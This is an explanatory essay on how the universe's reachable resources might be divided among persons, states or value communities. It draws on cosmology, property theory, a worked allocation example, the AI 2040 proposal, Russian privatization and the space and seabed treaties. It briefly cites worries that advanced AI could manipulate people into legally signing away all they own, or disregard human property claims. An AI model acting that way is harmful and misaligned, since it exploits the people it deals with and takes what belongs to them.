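# Who Should Hold Shares in the Resources of the Universe: Persons, States or Value Communities

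## What is being divided, and why it matters who holds the shares

The cosmic endowment is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. If humanity becomes able to settle space, probably with the help of advanced AI, someone will have to decide who is entitled to it. An entitlement here means a recognized claim to a share of the endowment. It may include rights to use the share, keep others out of it, sell it or pass it on.

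Individual persons, existing states or value communities could hold entitlements to the universe's resources. Value communities are groups that define themselves by what their members want done with resources, not by territory or descent. The kind of party that holds the entitlements is the unit of the division, and a weighting rule sets the size of each unit's share, for example equally or in proportion to membership. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the division matters because almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and their allocation among countries, companies or individuals could shape the future for a very long time.

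### How much there is

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so anything that leaves Earth today can only ever reach a finite set of galaxies, however long it travels. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), worked out the limit. Write a(t) for the size of space at time t relative to its size today, and c for the speed of light. A light signal that sets out now can cover, in present-day distances,

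R = ∫ c / a(t) dt, from now to infinity, ≈ 16.5 billion light-years.

The integral is finite because a(t) eventually grows exponentially. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) gives 16.6 billion for the same quantity. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already past this boundary.

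Ord estimates that the sphere contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, based on an estimated density of 0.0009 galaxies per cube a million light-years on a side. He rounds this to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty. These galaxies contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Divided among the roughly 8 billion people alive, 20 billion galaxies comes to about 2.5 per person.

"Galaxy" is a loose measure, though. The region holds about 20 billion times the ordinary matter of the Milky Way, but most of that matter is thin gas between the galaxies and may be unusable. Measured by starlight, the region is equivalent to only about a billion Milky Ways on Ord's figures, or an eighth of one per person. A treaty would have to specify which measure it used.

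The speed of travel matters even more. Spacecraft that sustain a fraction v of light speed can reach v times as far as light could, so the volume within reach is proportional to the cube of v. At 10 percent of light speed, they could reach only a thousandth of the matter, or about 20 million galaxies, which is one for every 400 people. Delay matters much less. About three galaxies move out of reach each year, or one part in 5 billion of the volume, so waiting a million years would reduce it by about 0.02 percent.

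So physics gives no reason to hurry the division, but politics might. Forethought worries that a country or company with a temporary technological lead could seize unclaimed resources inside the solar system, gain perhaps a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that falls on Earth, and outgrow everyone else without using force. The essay recommends delaying large claims and making early agreements explicitly temporary.

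Distance also limits what an owner on Earth could supervise. According to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, if settlers expand at about 26 percent of light speed, those in half of the volume they finally occupy can never send a signal home. The fraction of the volume from which a signal can reach home is 1/(1+v)³, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed. This falls to one eighth as v approaches 1. Nobody on Earth could audit the remaining seven eighths, or revise the terms on which settlers hold it. Ord estimates that after about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut every group of galaxies off from every other. A mistake in the division is therefore much easier to correct before settlers leave than after.

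These numbers all assume the standard cosmological model, in which the dark energy that drives the expansion stays constant. If the expansion stops accelerating, the limits no longer hold. The numbers also assume that no other intelligent life exists.

### Why divide it at all

Who holds the galaxies matters mainly because people might never agree on how best to use them. If everyone would eventually agree, a person, a state and a value community would all use them in the same way, and it would hardly matter who held them.

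People with very different worldviews agree today on the value of health, wealth and autonomy. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) warns against extrapolating from this, because these goods are means to almost any end. Suppose one person judges a life by how much pleasure it contains, and another by how far the person living it gets what they want. Both would like to cure malaria. With vastly more technology, the first might build minds that feel undifferentiated bliss and want hardly anything, and the second may see little value in that.

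More reflection might not close the gap between people's values. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. Forethought considers this argument under two alternative assumptions about morality. If there are no objective moral facts, ethics has many free parameters, and people have no particular reason to set them alike. Even two convinced utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If there are objective moral facts, people are more likely to reach the same beliefs, but most would probably find the truth alien and might decline to act on it. That last step looks weaker, since it is a guess about the content of a moral truth nobody has found. Still, a serious chance that people will disagree is enough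 reason to take disagreement into account when designing a division.

Abundance doesn't clearly remove the problem either, because much depends on how people value additional resources. If their values saturate, a small share nearly satisfies them. Someone who wants a long, comfortable life among friends has little use for a second galaxy. If their values are linear, each further galaxy is worth as much to them as the last. Once everyone is rich, most of what remains will go to people who still want more, and they need not be altruists. Forethought mentions people who might want galaxies the way collectors want coins, or ever more shrines to their own image.

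A division can work extremely well when one group has saturating values and the other has linear values. In Forethought's example, a group with common-sense ethics turns the Milky Way into its utopia, while a smaller group of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, takes every other reachable galaxy. Each gets a future close to the best it could hope for. *Stratified Utopia* bases a scheme on this idea, assigning shells around Earth to different kinds of value, with mundane ones nearest Earth and exotic ones further out. Two groups with linear and incompatible values can't bargain so easily, because a galaxy that one of them uses is mostly a loss to the other. They therefore fight mainly about the size of their shares.

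The best-known alternative assigns no shares. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", pooled across humankind, wherever those idealized wishes agree. Wishes would count by strength and clarity as well as number, so a strong preference of 10 percent could block a muddled preference of 60 percent. Yudkowsky rejected starting with a separate say for each individual, because a pooled process can later choose to hand power to individuals, whereas individual claims, once fixed, make any mistake in the rules between them permanent. This is a real drawback of dividing early. But pooling doesn't remove the question of division. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later reference page on the idea, the AI should leave alone the matters on which people's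 wishes fail to cohere. If the use of distant galaxies is such a matter, someone still has to determine who decides about them.

### Four choices inside one question

The question "Who gets the galaxies?" combines four separate choices: who holds title, who benefits, who decides on use, and how large each share is. A pension fund separates them. A trustee holds legal title to the assets, retired workers receive the income, a manager decides what to buy, and recorded contributions determine how much each worker is due.

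The same separation is possible in space. A state could hold title to a region as trustee, pay every resident an equal income from it, and let a parliament decide what to build there. Or persons could hold title and delegate all decisions to a value community. So someone who argues for "states" and someone who argues for "individuals" may not disagree, if the first means title and the second means benefit.

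The right to decide how galaxies are used matters most to anyone with strong views on what they are for. If a person wants distant galaxies left as wilderness, but the majority in that person's state wants to fill them with cities, an income from the cities is poor compensation.

How to weight the shares is a separate dispute, and no option is obviously neutral. A reader's comment on the Arbital page lists some candidates: equal weight for each living person, weight in proportion to current influence, equal weight for every human who ever lived, and weight for the people who would have existed in future generations. *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* criticizes a scenario in which shares follow each person's wealth in the decade when artificial general intelligence arrives. It argues that an accident of timing would then fix inequality forever.

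### A worked example

A hypothetical world has 1,000 people, 1,000 galaxies and three states. There are three incompatible views about what galaxies are for, called X, Y and Z. All three are linear, so each view's supporters want as many galaxies as possible to go to their own view.

| | Hold X | Hold Y | Hold Z | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State A | 360 | 120 | 120 | 600 |
| State B | 90 | 180 | 30 | 300 |
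| State C | 10 | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| World | 460 | 360 | 180 | 1,000 |

View X has exactly 60 percent support in state A, and view Y has exactly 60 percent support in each of states B and C. The next table shows how many galaxies serve each view under seven rules. "Majority" means the largest group in a state decides the use of all the state's galaxies. "Proportional" means the state divides its galaxies among the views according to their support.

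| Unit | Weighting rule | Decision inside the unit | X | Y | Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persons | Equal | Each person decides | 460 | 360 | 180 |
| States | By population | Majority | 600 | 400 | 0 |
| States | Equal | Majority | 333 | 667 | 0 |
| Value communities | Equal | Members agree | 333 | 333 | 333 |
| States | By population | Proportional | 460 | 360 | 180 |
| States | Equal | Proportional | 333 | 467 | 200 |
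| Value communities | By membership | Members agree | 460 | 360 | 180 |

Three of the rules give the same result, 460, 360 and 180, even though each uses a different unit. So changing the unit alone doesn't change the result, as long as every person counts equally and no one decides for anyone else.

Each person adds exactly one galaxy to the total whether shares go to persons or to population-weighted states under majority rule. The results differ only because state shares let a majority decide for everyone else in the state. Z drops from 180 galaxies under personal shares to none under state shares, because its supporters are a minority in every state. Of the 1,000 people, 400 live in a state that uses its galaxies for a view they reject. Even so, the 120 of them who support Y in state A see their view gain 40 galaxies overall, because Y has majorities in other states.

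The weighting rule affects the outcome even when the unit stays the same. If states vote by majority, switching from population-weighted to equal shares moves 267 galaxies from X to Y, even though no one has changed their mind or moved. A resident of C now accounts for 3.3 galaxies and a resident of A for 0.56, a ratio of six to one, and the 60 supporters of Y in state C control a third of the universe. Similarly, giving value communities equal shares instead of shares by membership gives Z 153 more galaxies, 127 from X and 27 from Y (figures are rounded). Each supporter of Z then counts for about two and a half times as much as a supporter of X.

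Some comparisons mix the two causes. Z loses all 180 of its galaxies in the move from persons to equal states with majority rule, and there is no unique way to divide that loss between the causes, because the effect of each depends on which is applied first. If the states are equalized first, Z rises to 200 galaxies and then loses all 200 under majority rule. If majority rule comes first, Z loses its 180 at once, and equalizing the states then makes no difference to it. But Z's loss needs majority rule, because equal weighting of states alone would have helped it.

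### Four tests for any division

A table like this shows who gets what at the start. Whether a division would last, and whether it would treat people acceptably, depends on four other things.

One is whether people can leave. An exit right consists of a member's right to leave a group and a rule for what share the member takes. The rule matters as much as the right to leave. If the 120 supporters of Z in state A can each leave with one galaxy, majority rule in A can no longer reduce their view's share to nothing. Leaving with nothing would only give them the freedom to live somewhere else.

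Many people will stay because of family or cost, or because they never hear that they can leave. A division also has to pass a test on how it treats internal minorities, the people who disagree with those who decide for their group. The 400 outvoted people in the example are one such minority. Value communities have them too, since two people who sign up for X may later discover that they meant different things by it.

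Groups will also reorganize in response to the rule. If value communities get equal shares, the supporters of X could split into two nominally separate communities. Each of the four communities would then get 250 galaxies, and the supporters of X would hold 500 instead of 333. A weighting rule is split-proof and merge-proof if no group gains by splitting or by merging with another. Shares by membership meet both conditions in this simple case, provided that nobody can manufacture members.

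Finally, powerful actors have to accept the division, or at least not overturn it. Each party compares its share with its disagreement point, which is what it gets, or expects to get, if there is no agreement. If state A could seize 700 galaxies on its own, none of the seven rules offers it enough. The comment on the Arbital page raises this objection to equal weights per person, which would sharply cut the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator whose cooperation the plan needs. *on owning galaxies* doubts that AI systems would respect human property claims.

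Forethought is more hopeful about a deal between great powers, arguing that 80 percent of a very large pie is much better than an 80 percent chance of all of it. That is plainly right for saturating values, but for linear values the two are worth exactly the same. A leader with linear values would therefore need some other reason to share, such as the resources that a fight would destroy.

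## Giving shares to persons

The simplest division gives every person the same share and lets each decide how to use it. A majority then cannot spend anyone else's share on something that person rejects, as happened to 400 of the 1,000 people under majority rule in the worked example. Most of the arguments for equal personal shares come from a much older dispute about land.

### From land to equal shares

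John Locke argued in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that God gave the world to humankind in common, and that individuals could make parts of it their own through labor. In his view, people own themselves and therefore their work, so someone who clears a field mixes that work with the soil and comes to own the field. Locke added a condition, which philosophers call the Lockean proviso, that there must be "enough, and as good, left in common for others".

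The proviso is easy to meet while land is plentiful. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), showed that once land runs out, the proviso voids every earlier claim. Suppose Z finds nothing left to take. Then Y, who took the last plot, failed to leave enough for Z, so Y's claim is void. But X's earlier claim left Y with no plot that Y could rightfully take, so X's claim is void too, and so on back to the first settler. Nozick preferred a weaker condition, under which people may take something if this leaves nobody worse off than if it had stayed unowned.

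The two conditions lead to very different results in space. Only 20 billion galaxies are reachable, so on a strict reading of Locke a settler may take only as much as leaves an equally good share for everyone else, or about 2.5 galaxies each for 8 billion people. Under Nozick's condition, a single company could perhaps take them all, since nobody gets anything from distant galaxies today. But Nozick doubted that labor could establish so large a claim. He asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe.

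Hillel Steiner kept the strict condition. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), he gives each person two basic rights, to own themselves and to have an equal share of natural resources. Because resources differ in quality, he measures shares by value. If N people share a world whose raw resources are worth V, a person who holds raw resources worth v owes v − V/N to a global fund. People who hold less than V/N draw from the fund. If an equal share were 2.5 average galaxies, someone who owned ten would owe the value of 7.5, but nothing for what they had built there.

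Mathias Risse argues in *On Global Justice* (2012) that humanity owns the Earth in common, because everyone needs its resources to live and nobody created them. In his view, this gives each person a right to the opportunity to meet their basic needs, but not a right to an equal share of the resources. One of his objections to equal division is that nobody has a good way to value all the Earth's resources together. Oil, for example, was worth little before engines, and its value will change again with technology.

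### Do the arguments work for galaxies?

The premise that nobody created the resources holds even more clearly in space. People have drained, fenced and built their lives around almost every field on Earth, and an equal division would have to override their claims. If no other intelligent life exists, nobody has claims of this kind to distant galaxies.

The premise about need is much weaker there, because a small part of the solar system could meet everyone's basic needs. Risse's argument therefore supports a guaranteed minimum for everyone but has little bearing on the other 20 billion galaxies. A defender of equal shares has to rely on a different principle, that any unequal split of something needs a justification if nobody has a special claim to it. Someone who rejects that principle could accept a guaranteed minimum and let the rest go to whoever gets there first.

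If settlers based their claims on the effort of designing and launching spacecraft, those claims could be far out of proportion to the work, because a probe that can build copies of itself might let whoever launched the first one claim a galaxy with almost no further effort. Steiner's rule handles this reasonably well, since settlers keep whatever value they add and share only the value of the raw matter.

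Risse's worry about valuation can be partly answered. Remote galaxies are so numerous that large bundles with the same total mass or starlight would be worth roughly the same. Nearby galaxies are harder to value because people will disagree about how much closeness to Earth matters. Ronald Dworkin's *What Is Equality? Part 2* (1981) describes an auction that needs no official price list. Shipwrecked people on an island each receive the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for everything on it. The auction runs until nobody prefers someone else's bundle. In space, a person who wants to stay in touch with Earth could bid for one nearby galaxy, while a person who only wants matter could bid for several remote ones.

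### Who counts as a person

Nearly a third of the people alive are under 18. Children have as strong a claim to a share as anyone, because none of the arguments above depends on the holder being an adult, and a share would last long after childhood. But someone has to hold their shares until they grow up. A parent with the power to sell a child's galaxies might use it, so a trustee without that power would be safer.

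People not yet born are a harder case. A fixed cut-off date would exclude around 350,000 children on the first day, since about 130 million are born each year. At that rate, it would have excluded as many people as it included after about 62 years. Those excluded would depend on gifts and inheritance, so their prospects would follow their family's.

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 set a cut-off of this kind. It created corporations to hold land and money for Alaska Natives, and gave stock only to those alive on 18 December 1971, so shareholders' siblings born after that date got none. In 1987 Congress allowed shareholders to vote to issue stock to people born later, and several corporations have since issued it.

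The alternative is to reserve shares for later generations. If the first 8 billion people receive only 1.25 galaxies each, the next 8 billion can receive the same, but at current birth rates the reserve runs out after 62 years. If births never stop, no rule can give everyone who will ever live the same permanent share, because an equal division of G galaxies among N people gives each G/N, which falls toward zero as N grows. Releasing half of the remainder to each generation would never exhaust the reserve, but if generations stayed the same size, each person would get half as much as a person in the previous generation.

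Steiner's theory suggests a way around this. He denies that people have a natural right to leave property to heirs, so the holdings of the dead return to the common pool. A galaxy would then belong to someone only for life. This works if deaths roughly keep pace with births. But if medicine ends aging, almost nothing returns to the pool. And if lifespans stay as they are, nobody who remains on Earth will live to see a probe reach even the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away.

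A fixed cut-off date at least makes it pointless to have more children, or to copy digital minds, in order to collect more shares. This works only if governments announce the date after it has passed, because a future date would give people a reason to do either before then.

The date also matters to people who will die before the division. About 60 million people die each year, so if governments agreed on the rules in 2030 and divided the endowment in 2040, about 600 million people would die in between. If only survivors received shares, older people would have a strong reason to oppose any delay, including a delay to make AI safer. Claims that take effect in 2030 and pass to heirs would avoid this.

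Including everyone who ever lived would go too far in the other direction. The Population Reference Bureau estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. Equal shares for all of them would leave the living with around 7 percent. Since the dead can't use their shares, their descendants would collect the other 93 percent, and those with the best family records would probably get the most.

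A register of living people would have gaps too. The World Bank estimated in the early 2020s that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. A division that relied on existing documents could leave out a tenth of humanity, mostly the poorest.

### The proposal in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* (Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, July 2026) includes personal shares in a wider plan for the arrival of superintelligence. In Plan A, the path it recommends, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario discusses dividing space only in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team feared Washington policymakers would find talk of galaxy auctions too strange.

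People who have debated the scheme say everyone receives tickets, which are claims on space resources. A commenter on the announcement, *ai 2040 plan a*, puts each person's tickets at an expected ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or about two galaxies. Holders may sell their claims for assets on Earth, and the epilogue accepts that wealthy buyers could end up with far more than others. The supplement considers a waiting period before the first sale, though it describes even that as somewhat paternalistic. It also considers releasing the resources in stages, and the epilogue mentions reserving a tenth for people who behaved altruistically. This reward would be easy to game, since people could behave well just to receive it.

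The method of allocation matters as much as who receives tickets. A lottery gives everyone the same chance but leads to unequal holdings, which people with saturating values would like much less than an equal grant. How close an auction comes to an equal grant depends on what bidders pay with. If everyone has the same number of tokens to bid, as on Dworkin's island, the auction only settles who gets which galaxies, but if people bid with money, the rich get most of the universe at the outset.

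These details aren't meant to be final. A co-author of the scenario told a commenter that the epilogue was meant to make a possible solution concrete, and that in practice people should mostly hand such questions to AIs, which might be philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all of them. According to *Introducing Plan A*, superintelligences would help plan the future in space in consultation with human governments. So states would influence the outcome even if persons held every share.

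Another commenter objects to equal shares because they would give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. One reply is that the main alternative is an all-out contest over whose values win, and that after centuries of religious war, agreements to live and let live have worked better than most other deals. The person who gave this reply also expects dogmatic settlers to change their beliefs within a few thousand years anyway. That is much less convincing because, as a further commenter notes, believers could ask their AI systems to keep them faithful. But the first reply doesn't depend on it. Any rule that denies shares to people with bad values also needs someone to judge values, and the judges might be fanatics.

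Personal owners would also need protection, since an individual can't defend a galaxy. The supplement suggests that every probe sent to settle another star system could carry a superintelligent guard to stop the colony from seizing other people's resources. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea. Punishing a conquest afterwards wouldn't work, because nearby galaxies may not learn of it for millions of years. The guard would therefore be more powerful than the colony from the start, stay that way, and let no probe leave without a copy of itself. The scheme has serious risks, since a flaw shared by every copy would expose every colony. Forethought would probably oppose it without a guarantee that the guard would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

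### What a galaxy might sell for

If owners may sell their shares, the resulting inequality depends on the price. One rough estimate from early 2026 puts an average galaxy at between $250 and $25,000, measured as money invested in the stock market today. The upper figure comes from dividing the world's assets, about $500 trillion, by 20 billion galaxies. Counting only the $260 trillion in investable assets gives $13,000.

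The lower figure is $250 per galaxy, or 1 percent of the world's assets for all of them. If buyers paid less, a later government would probably call the sale unfair and reverse it, or shoot down the buyers' probes. Between these limits, the price depends on how much people care about resources billions of light-years away. A millionth of the endowment, or 20,000 galaxies, would cost between $5 million and $500 million, which many thousands of people could afford today.

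The upper figure assumes that the buyers are paying for every galaxy at once. It is limited by their budget and doesn't measure what a galaxy is worth to someone who already owns one. In a scheme of personal shares, owners can refuse to sell, so one commenter on *ai 2040 plan a* doubts that there is enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of ticket holders, even if most care only mildly about space.

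If buyers spend a total of B dollars and owners accept p dollars per galaxy, the buyers get B/p galaxies, up to the full 20 billion.

| Price owners accept | Share bought with 1% of world assets | Share bought with 10% of world assets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $250 | 100% | 100% |
| $2,500 | 10% | 100% |
| $25,000 | 1% | 10% |
| $250,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

So the commenter is right if most owners hold out for $25,000 or more, and wrong if they would take $250. Owners would have little need for cash in the scenario *Introducing Plan A* describes, where a citizen's dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. But some things, such as a house on a particular stretch of coast, stay scarce however rich everyone becomes. People who own such things could still trade them for galaxies, which is probably the most likely way for old wealth to turn into cosmic wealth.

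Gradual sales could also concentrate ownership. *dos capital* sets out the conditions under which inequality would grow without limit: returns on capital stay high, machines replace all labor, people remain the main owners of capital and invest sensibly, governments redistribute little, and property claims hold at any scale. Patient investors would then end up owning galaxies. Several of these conditions could easily fail, but letting people sell their shares freely and protecting every purchase forever would help property claims hold at that scale. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes the result many people fear, in which a few immortal trillionaires control most of the cosmic endowment.

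The prospect of freely sellable shares could do harm even before the resources are divided. People who expect to buy galaxies with today's money have a reason to take reckless bets now and to fight safety measures that might delay their gains.

### Russia's vouchers

Critics of free sale point to Russia, which gave its citizens tradable claims on state industry. From October 1992, every citizen, including children born by the start of that September, could collect one voucher for a fee of 25 rubles. About 148 million people qualified and nearly all took part. Each voucher had a face value of 10,000 rubles. Its holder could exchange it for company shares at an auction, put it into an investment fund or sell it to anyone for cash. The vouchers expired in mid-1994.

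Many people sold their vouchers quickly. Prices had risen about 26-fold during 1992, which destroyed most household savings, and few people could tell what a share in a Soviet factory was worth. For most of the program a voucher cost less than about $20. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny (1995), in *Privatizing Russia*, calculated that, at voucher prices, all of Russian industry was worth under $12 billion, about as much as one large American food company.

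By the end, the program had privatized around 15,000 companies that employed about two thirds of the industrial workforce. But vouchers usually bought less than a third of a company. In roughly three quarters of firms, workers and managers chose an option that let them buy 51 percent of the shares at a price based on old book values, which inflation had made very low. Managers often then gained control.

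The most famous fortunes came later, from the loans-for-shares scheme of 1995. The government gave a few bankers stakes in about a dozen major companies as collateral for loans that it then failed to repay. One bank got 38 percent of Norilsk Nickel, a huge metals producer, for $170 million. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2005) found that 22 business groups controlled about 40 percent of Russian industry by 2003.

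This weakens Russia's example as an argument against free sale. Cheap voucher sales did help some buyers build large holdings, but a ban on selling vouchers would have left both the insiders' discount and the loans-for-shares scheme in place. Russian sellers were also poor and faced a deadline, whereas people in *AI 2040* would be rich and could wait. But like the Russians, they would not know the value of what they were selling, since nobody knows what a galaxy will be worth.

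Even small shareholders in Russia who kept their shares often lost out, because managers issued new stock to allies or moved profits into their own companies, and the courts rarely stopped them. Someone on Earth who owns a galaxy but depends on another party's probes to reach it could be in much the same position.

### Banning or limiting sales

The strictest remedy is to make shares inalienable, meaning owners can't transfer them. One critic of *AI 2040* proposes banning sales, thousand-year leases and loans secured on a galaxy. Existing law has similar rules. Americans can't sign over their future Social Security benefits, and most countries forbid selling organs.

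The critic's main argument is that unequal shares would lead to unequal lifespans. A person who runs on a computer needs energy for every further year, so someone with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one. If the number of galaxies each person gets depends on how rich they were when advanced AI arrived, so does how long they can live. This is a serious argument if each extra year is as valuable as the last, but that is hard to judge at this scale. Fusing the hydrogen in a galaxy like the Milky Way would release enough energy to run a 20-watt human brain for about 10⁴⁷ years, if someone could store it that long. Many people might trade some of those years for something they want sooner.

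A ban would stop them, but it would also block trades between people with saturating values and people with linear ones. If nine people in ten had no use for distant galaxies, a complete ban could leave up to 18 billion of them idle. Cargo could not return from most galaxies, which weakens the critic's expectation that nearly everyone would find some use for their share, if only by mining it and sending the output home. If cargo returns at the same speed as the outbound craft, the round trip doubles the distance, so cargo can come from at most half as far away as the craft could reach, a region with one eighth of the volume.

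Owners could instead let others use their galaxies without selling them. But this can concentrate control just as sales do. In Czechoslovakia's 1992 privatization, people received voucher points that they couldn't legally sell. They placed about 70 percent of the points with investment funds, and a few funds came to dominate. A ban on sales would therefore need limits on how much any one manager could control.

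The charge of paternalism is strongest when sellers understand what they are giving up, and weaker if the buyer is far more intelligent than they are. *on owning galaxies* warns that an advanced AI could surely find a legally binding way to get people to sign away everything they own. A waiting period would do little to prevent that, though it would help people who would otherwise sell before they know what their share is worth.

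Alaska's corporations offer a more flexible model. The 1971 act barred shareholders from selling their stock for 20 years, although they could leave it to heirs. Before the ban ran out, Congress extended it indefinitely, but let each corporation's shareholders vote to end it.

A ban on sales could also cover only part of each share. If everyone had to keep half a galaxy but could sell their other two, then 4 billion galaxies, or 20 percent of the total, would stay evenly spread among the original owners and their heirs whatever happened in the market. Half a galaxy would far exceed anyone's basic needs, and 16 billion galaxies could still be traded freely.

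## Giving shares to states, and what the space and seabed treaties provide

States govern nearly all the land on Earth, but the treaties on outer space and the deep seabed forbid them to own any part of either. Under these treaties, states vote on rules, receive money and answer for the companies they license, while the resource belongs to nobody or to humanity as a whole. Giving each state title to its own galaxies would therefore require a new kind of treaty.

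### What the space treaties allow

The basic text is the 1967 *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, known as the Outer Space Treaty. Every country that has launched people into space has joined it. Article I makes the use of space "the province of all mankind" and leaves all states free to explore it. Article II bars national appropriation, whether by a claim of sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. The ban has no distance limit, so on a plain reading it covers the furthest galaxy as well as the Moon. But any party can withdraw with a year's notice, so the treaty is a weak guarantee for journeys that take millions of years.

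Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, each state is responsible for what its companies do in space and has to authorize and supervise them. Under Article VIII, it keeps jurisdiction over the spacecraft on its register and the people aboard. A state can therefore govern a base on Mars without owning the ground underneath.

Lawyers disagree about whether a company could own the ground. Zitelmann (2026), in *What history can teach us about the future of property rights*, points out that the treaty does not explicitly mention private ownership, and argues that whoever starts building a settlement on Mars should get the surrounding land. But a title deed is worth little unless a state enforces it, and a state that enforces exclusive ownership of Martian land comes close to the appropriation that Article II forbids.

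Ownership of what people extract is easier to defend. The United States passed a law in 2015 that lets its citizens own material they mine in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the sea. The comparison works for a few tonnes of lunar ice, but not for a civilization that could take a planet apart, because whoever owned the extracted material would then own the whole planet.

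States and companies can also shut others out without claiming to own anything. *The Moon*, a November 2026 post by the Open Lunar Foundation, which promotes shared management of lunar resources, warns that whoever first installs a nuclear reactor at the Moon's south pole could keep everyone else outside a perimeter around it.

The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further than the Outer Space Treaty. Article 11 declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, and bars any state, organization or person from owning the surface, the subsurface or resources still in place. The parties promise to set up an international regime once mining is about to become feasible, and its purposes must include sharing the benefits equitably. The sharing must give special consideration to the needs of developing countries and to the efforts of countries that contributed to exploration, but the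 agreement does not specify how much weight each should get.

Fewer than 20 states have joined the agreement, and the major powers stayed out partly because they feared that shared control would deter investment. It also applies only within the solar system, so it would not cover other galaxies even if every state joined.

### How the seabed system works

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) contains two different models. Near the coast, it gave shares to states by granting each coastal state exclusive rights to the resources within 200 nautical miles of its shore. These zones together cover more than a third of the ocean. Tuvalu, a Pacific country with 26 square kilometres of land, controls several hundred thousand square kilometres of sea, and fishing licences bring in a large part of its government's income. Landlocked states got no zone. This model has no obvious counterpart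 in space, since no state on Earth is meaningfully closer than another to a distant galaxy.

Where a continental shelf extends beyond 200 nautical miles, Article 82 lets the coastal state keep the minerals but requires it to pay for them. Payments start at 1 percent of the value of production in a site's sixth year and rise to 7 percent from the twelfth, and the money is distributed among the convention's members. This is probably the closest example in existing law of a state share that carries a duty to everyone else.

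Part XI covers the seabed beyond all national limits, which the convention calls the Area. All rights in its minerals belong to humanity as a whole. The International Seabed Authority, an organization in Jamaica with more than 170 members, acts on humanity's behalf. A mine would go through these steps:

1. A company finds a sponsor. It needs the backing of a member state whose nationality it has, or whose nationals control it. The sponsor must pass suitable laws and supervise the company. An international tribunal advised in 2011 that a sponsor that does this properly isn't liable if the company causes damage anyway.
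2. The company marks out an area large enough for two mines and splits it into two parts of equal estimated value. The Authority chooses one as a reserved area, for developing states or for the Enterprise, a mining company that the Authority itself would run. The applicant gets the other. (For some types of deposit, applicants can offer a stake in a joint venture instead.)
3. The company explores its part and later applies for a contract to mine. It never owns the seabed, but it would own the minerals it brings up.
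4. The company pays royalties to the Authority.
5. The Authority covers its own running costs. It also has to set money aside for developing countries whose mines on land lose business to the seabed. It then shares what remains.

Step 2 works the way children share a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. An applicant that hid the best deposits in one part would risk losing them. A similar rule could work for galaxies, because whoever launches the first probes will probably know most about their destinations. The launcher could propose two regions, and a body acting for everyone else could choose one to keep.

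But half the resource is worth much less to people who can't use it. Nauru and Tonga sponsor subsidiaries of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, to explore reserved areas. This is legal, and the two states get fees and some influence, but most of the profit from a mine would go to the kind of company that the reserved areas were supposed to balance. A 1994 agreement, which industrial countries had demanded before they would join, freed members from any duty to fund the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company, which therefore exists mostly on paper.

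### The sharing formulas

Article 140 requires the International Seabed Authority to share financial benefits equitably, with particular attention to developing states and to peoples without self-government, but it doesn't define "equitably". The Authority's *Equitable Sharing of Financial and other Economic Benefits from Deep-Seabed Mining*, a technical study for its Finance Committee, tries to quantify the term. The study's foreword offers the approach as a template for other shared resources, including "celestial resources".

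The study's original formula, from 2019, starts from population and adjusts for income:

share of state i = Pᵢ(G/gᵢ)^η ÷ Σⱼ Pⱼ(G/gⱼ)^η

Here P is a state's share of the members' total population, g is its income per head, and G is the average for all members. The exponent η sets how strongly the formula favours poor countries. If η is 0, states get shares in proportion to population. If η is 1, a country with half another's income per head gets twice as much per head. G cancels out because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

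The study chooses η by treating each state's payments to the UN budget as an income tax. It then calculates how much more a dollar must matter to a poor state than to a rich one for the tax to be an equal sacrifice for all. This gives an η of about 1. The method is a clever way to learn what states consider fair, because they settled the UN budget without thinking about seabed minerals. But states also haggle hard over their UN dues, so the result partly reflects bargaining power.

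Ghana, for example, had 0.44 percent of the members' population and an average income of $1,488, against $14,359 for the members as a whole. Its income weight under the formula is therefore about 9.6. Ghana would get 0.66 percent of the money once all the shares are scaled to add up to 100 percent. India would get the largest share, about 31 percent.

The Finance Committee was uneasy about such a wide spread, so the study added two variants. One puts a floor and a ceiling on the original shares. The other takes the geometric mean of a state's population share and its income weight (the square root of their product), then scales the results. The study finds all three usable but rates the geometric mean best, based on standard measures of inequality and welfare.

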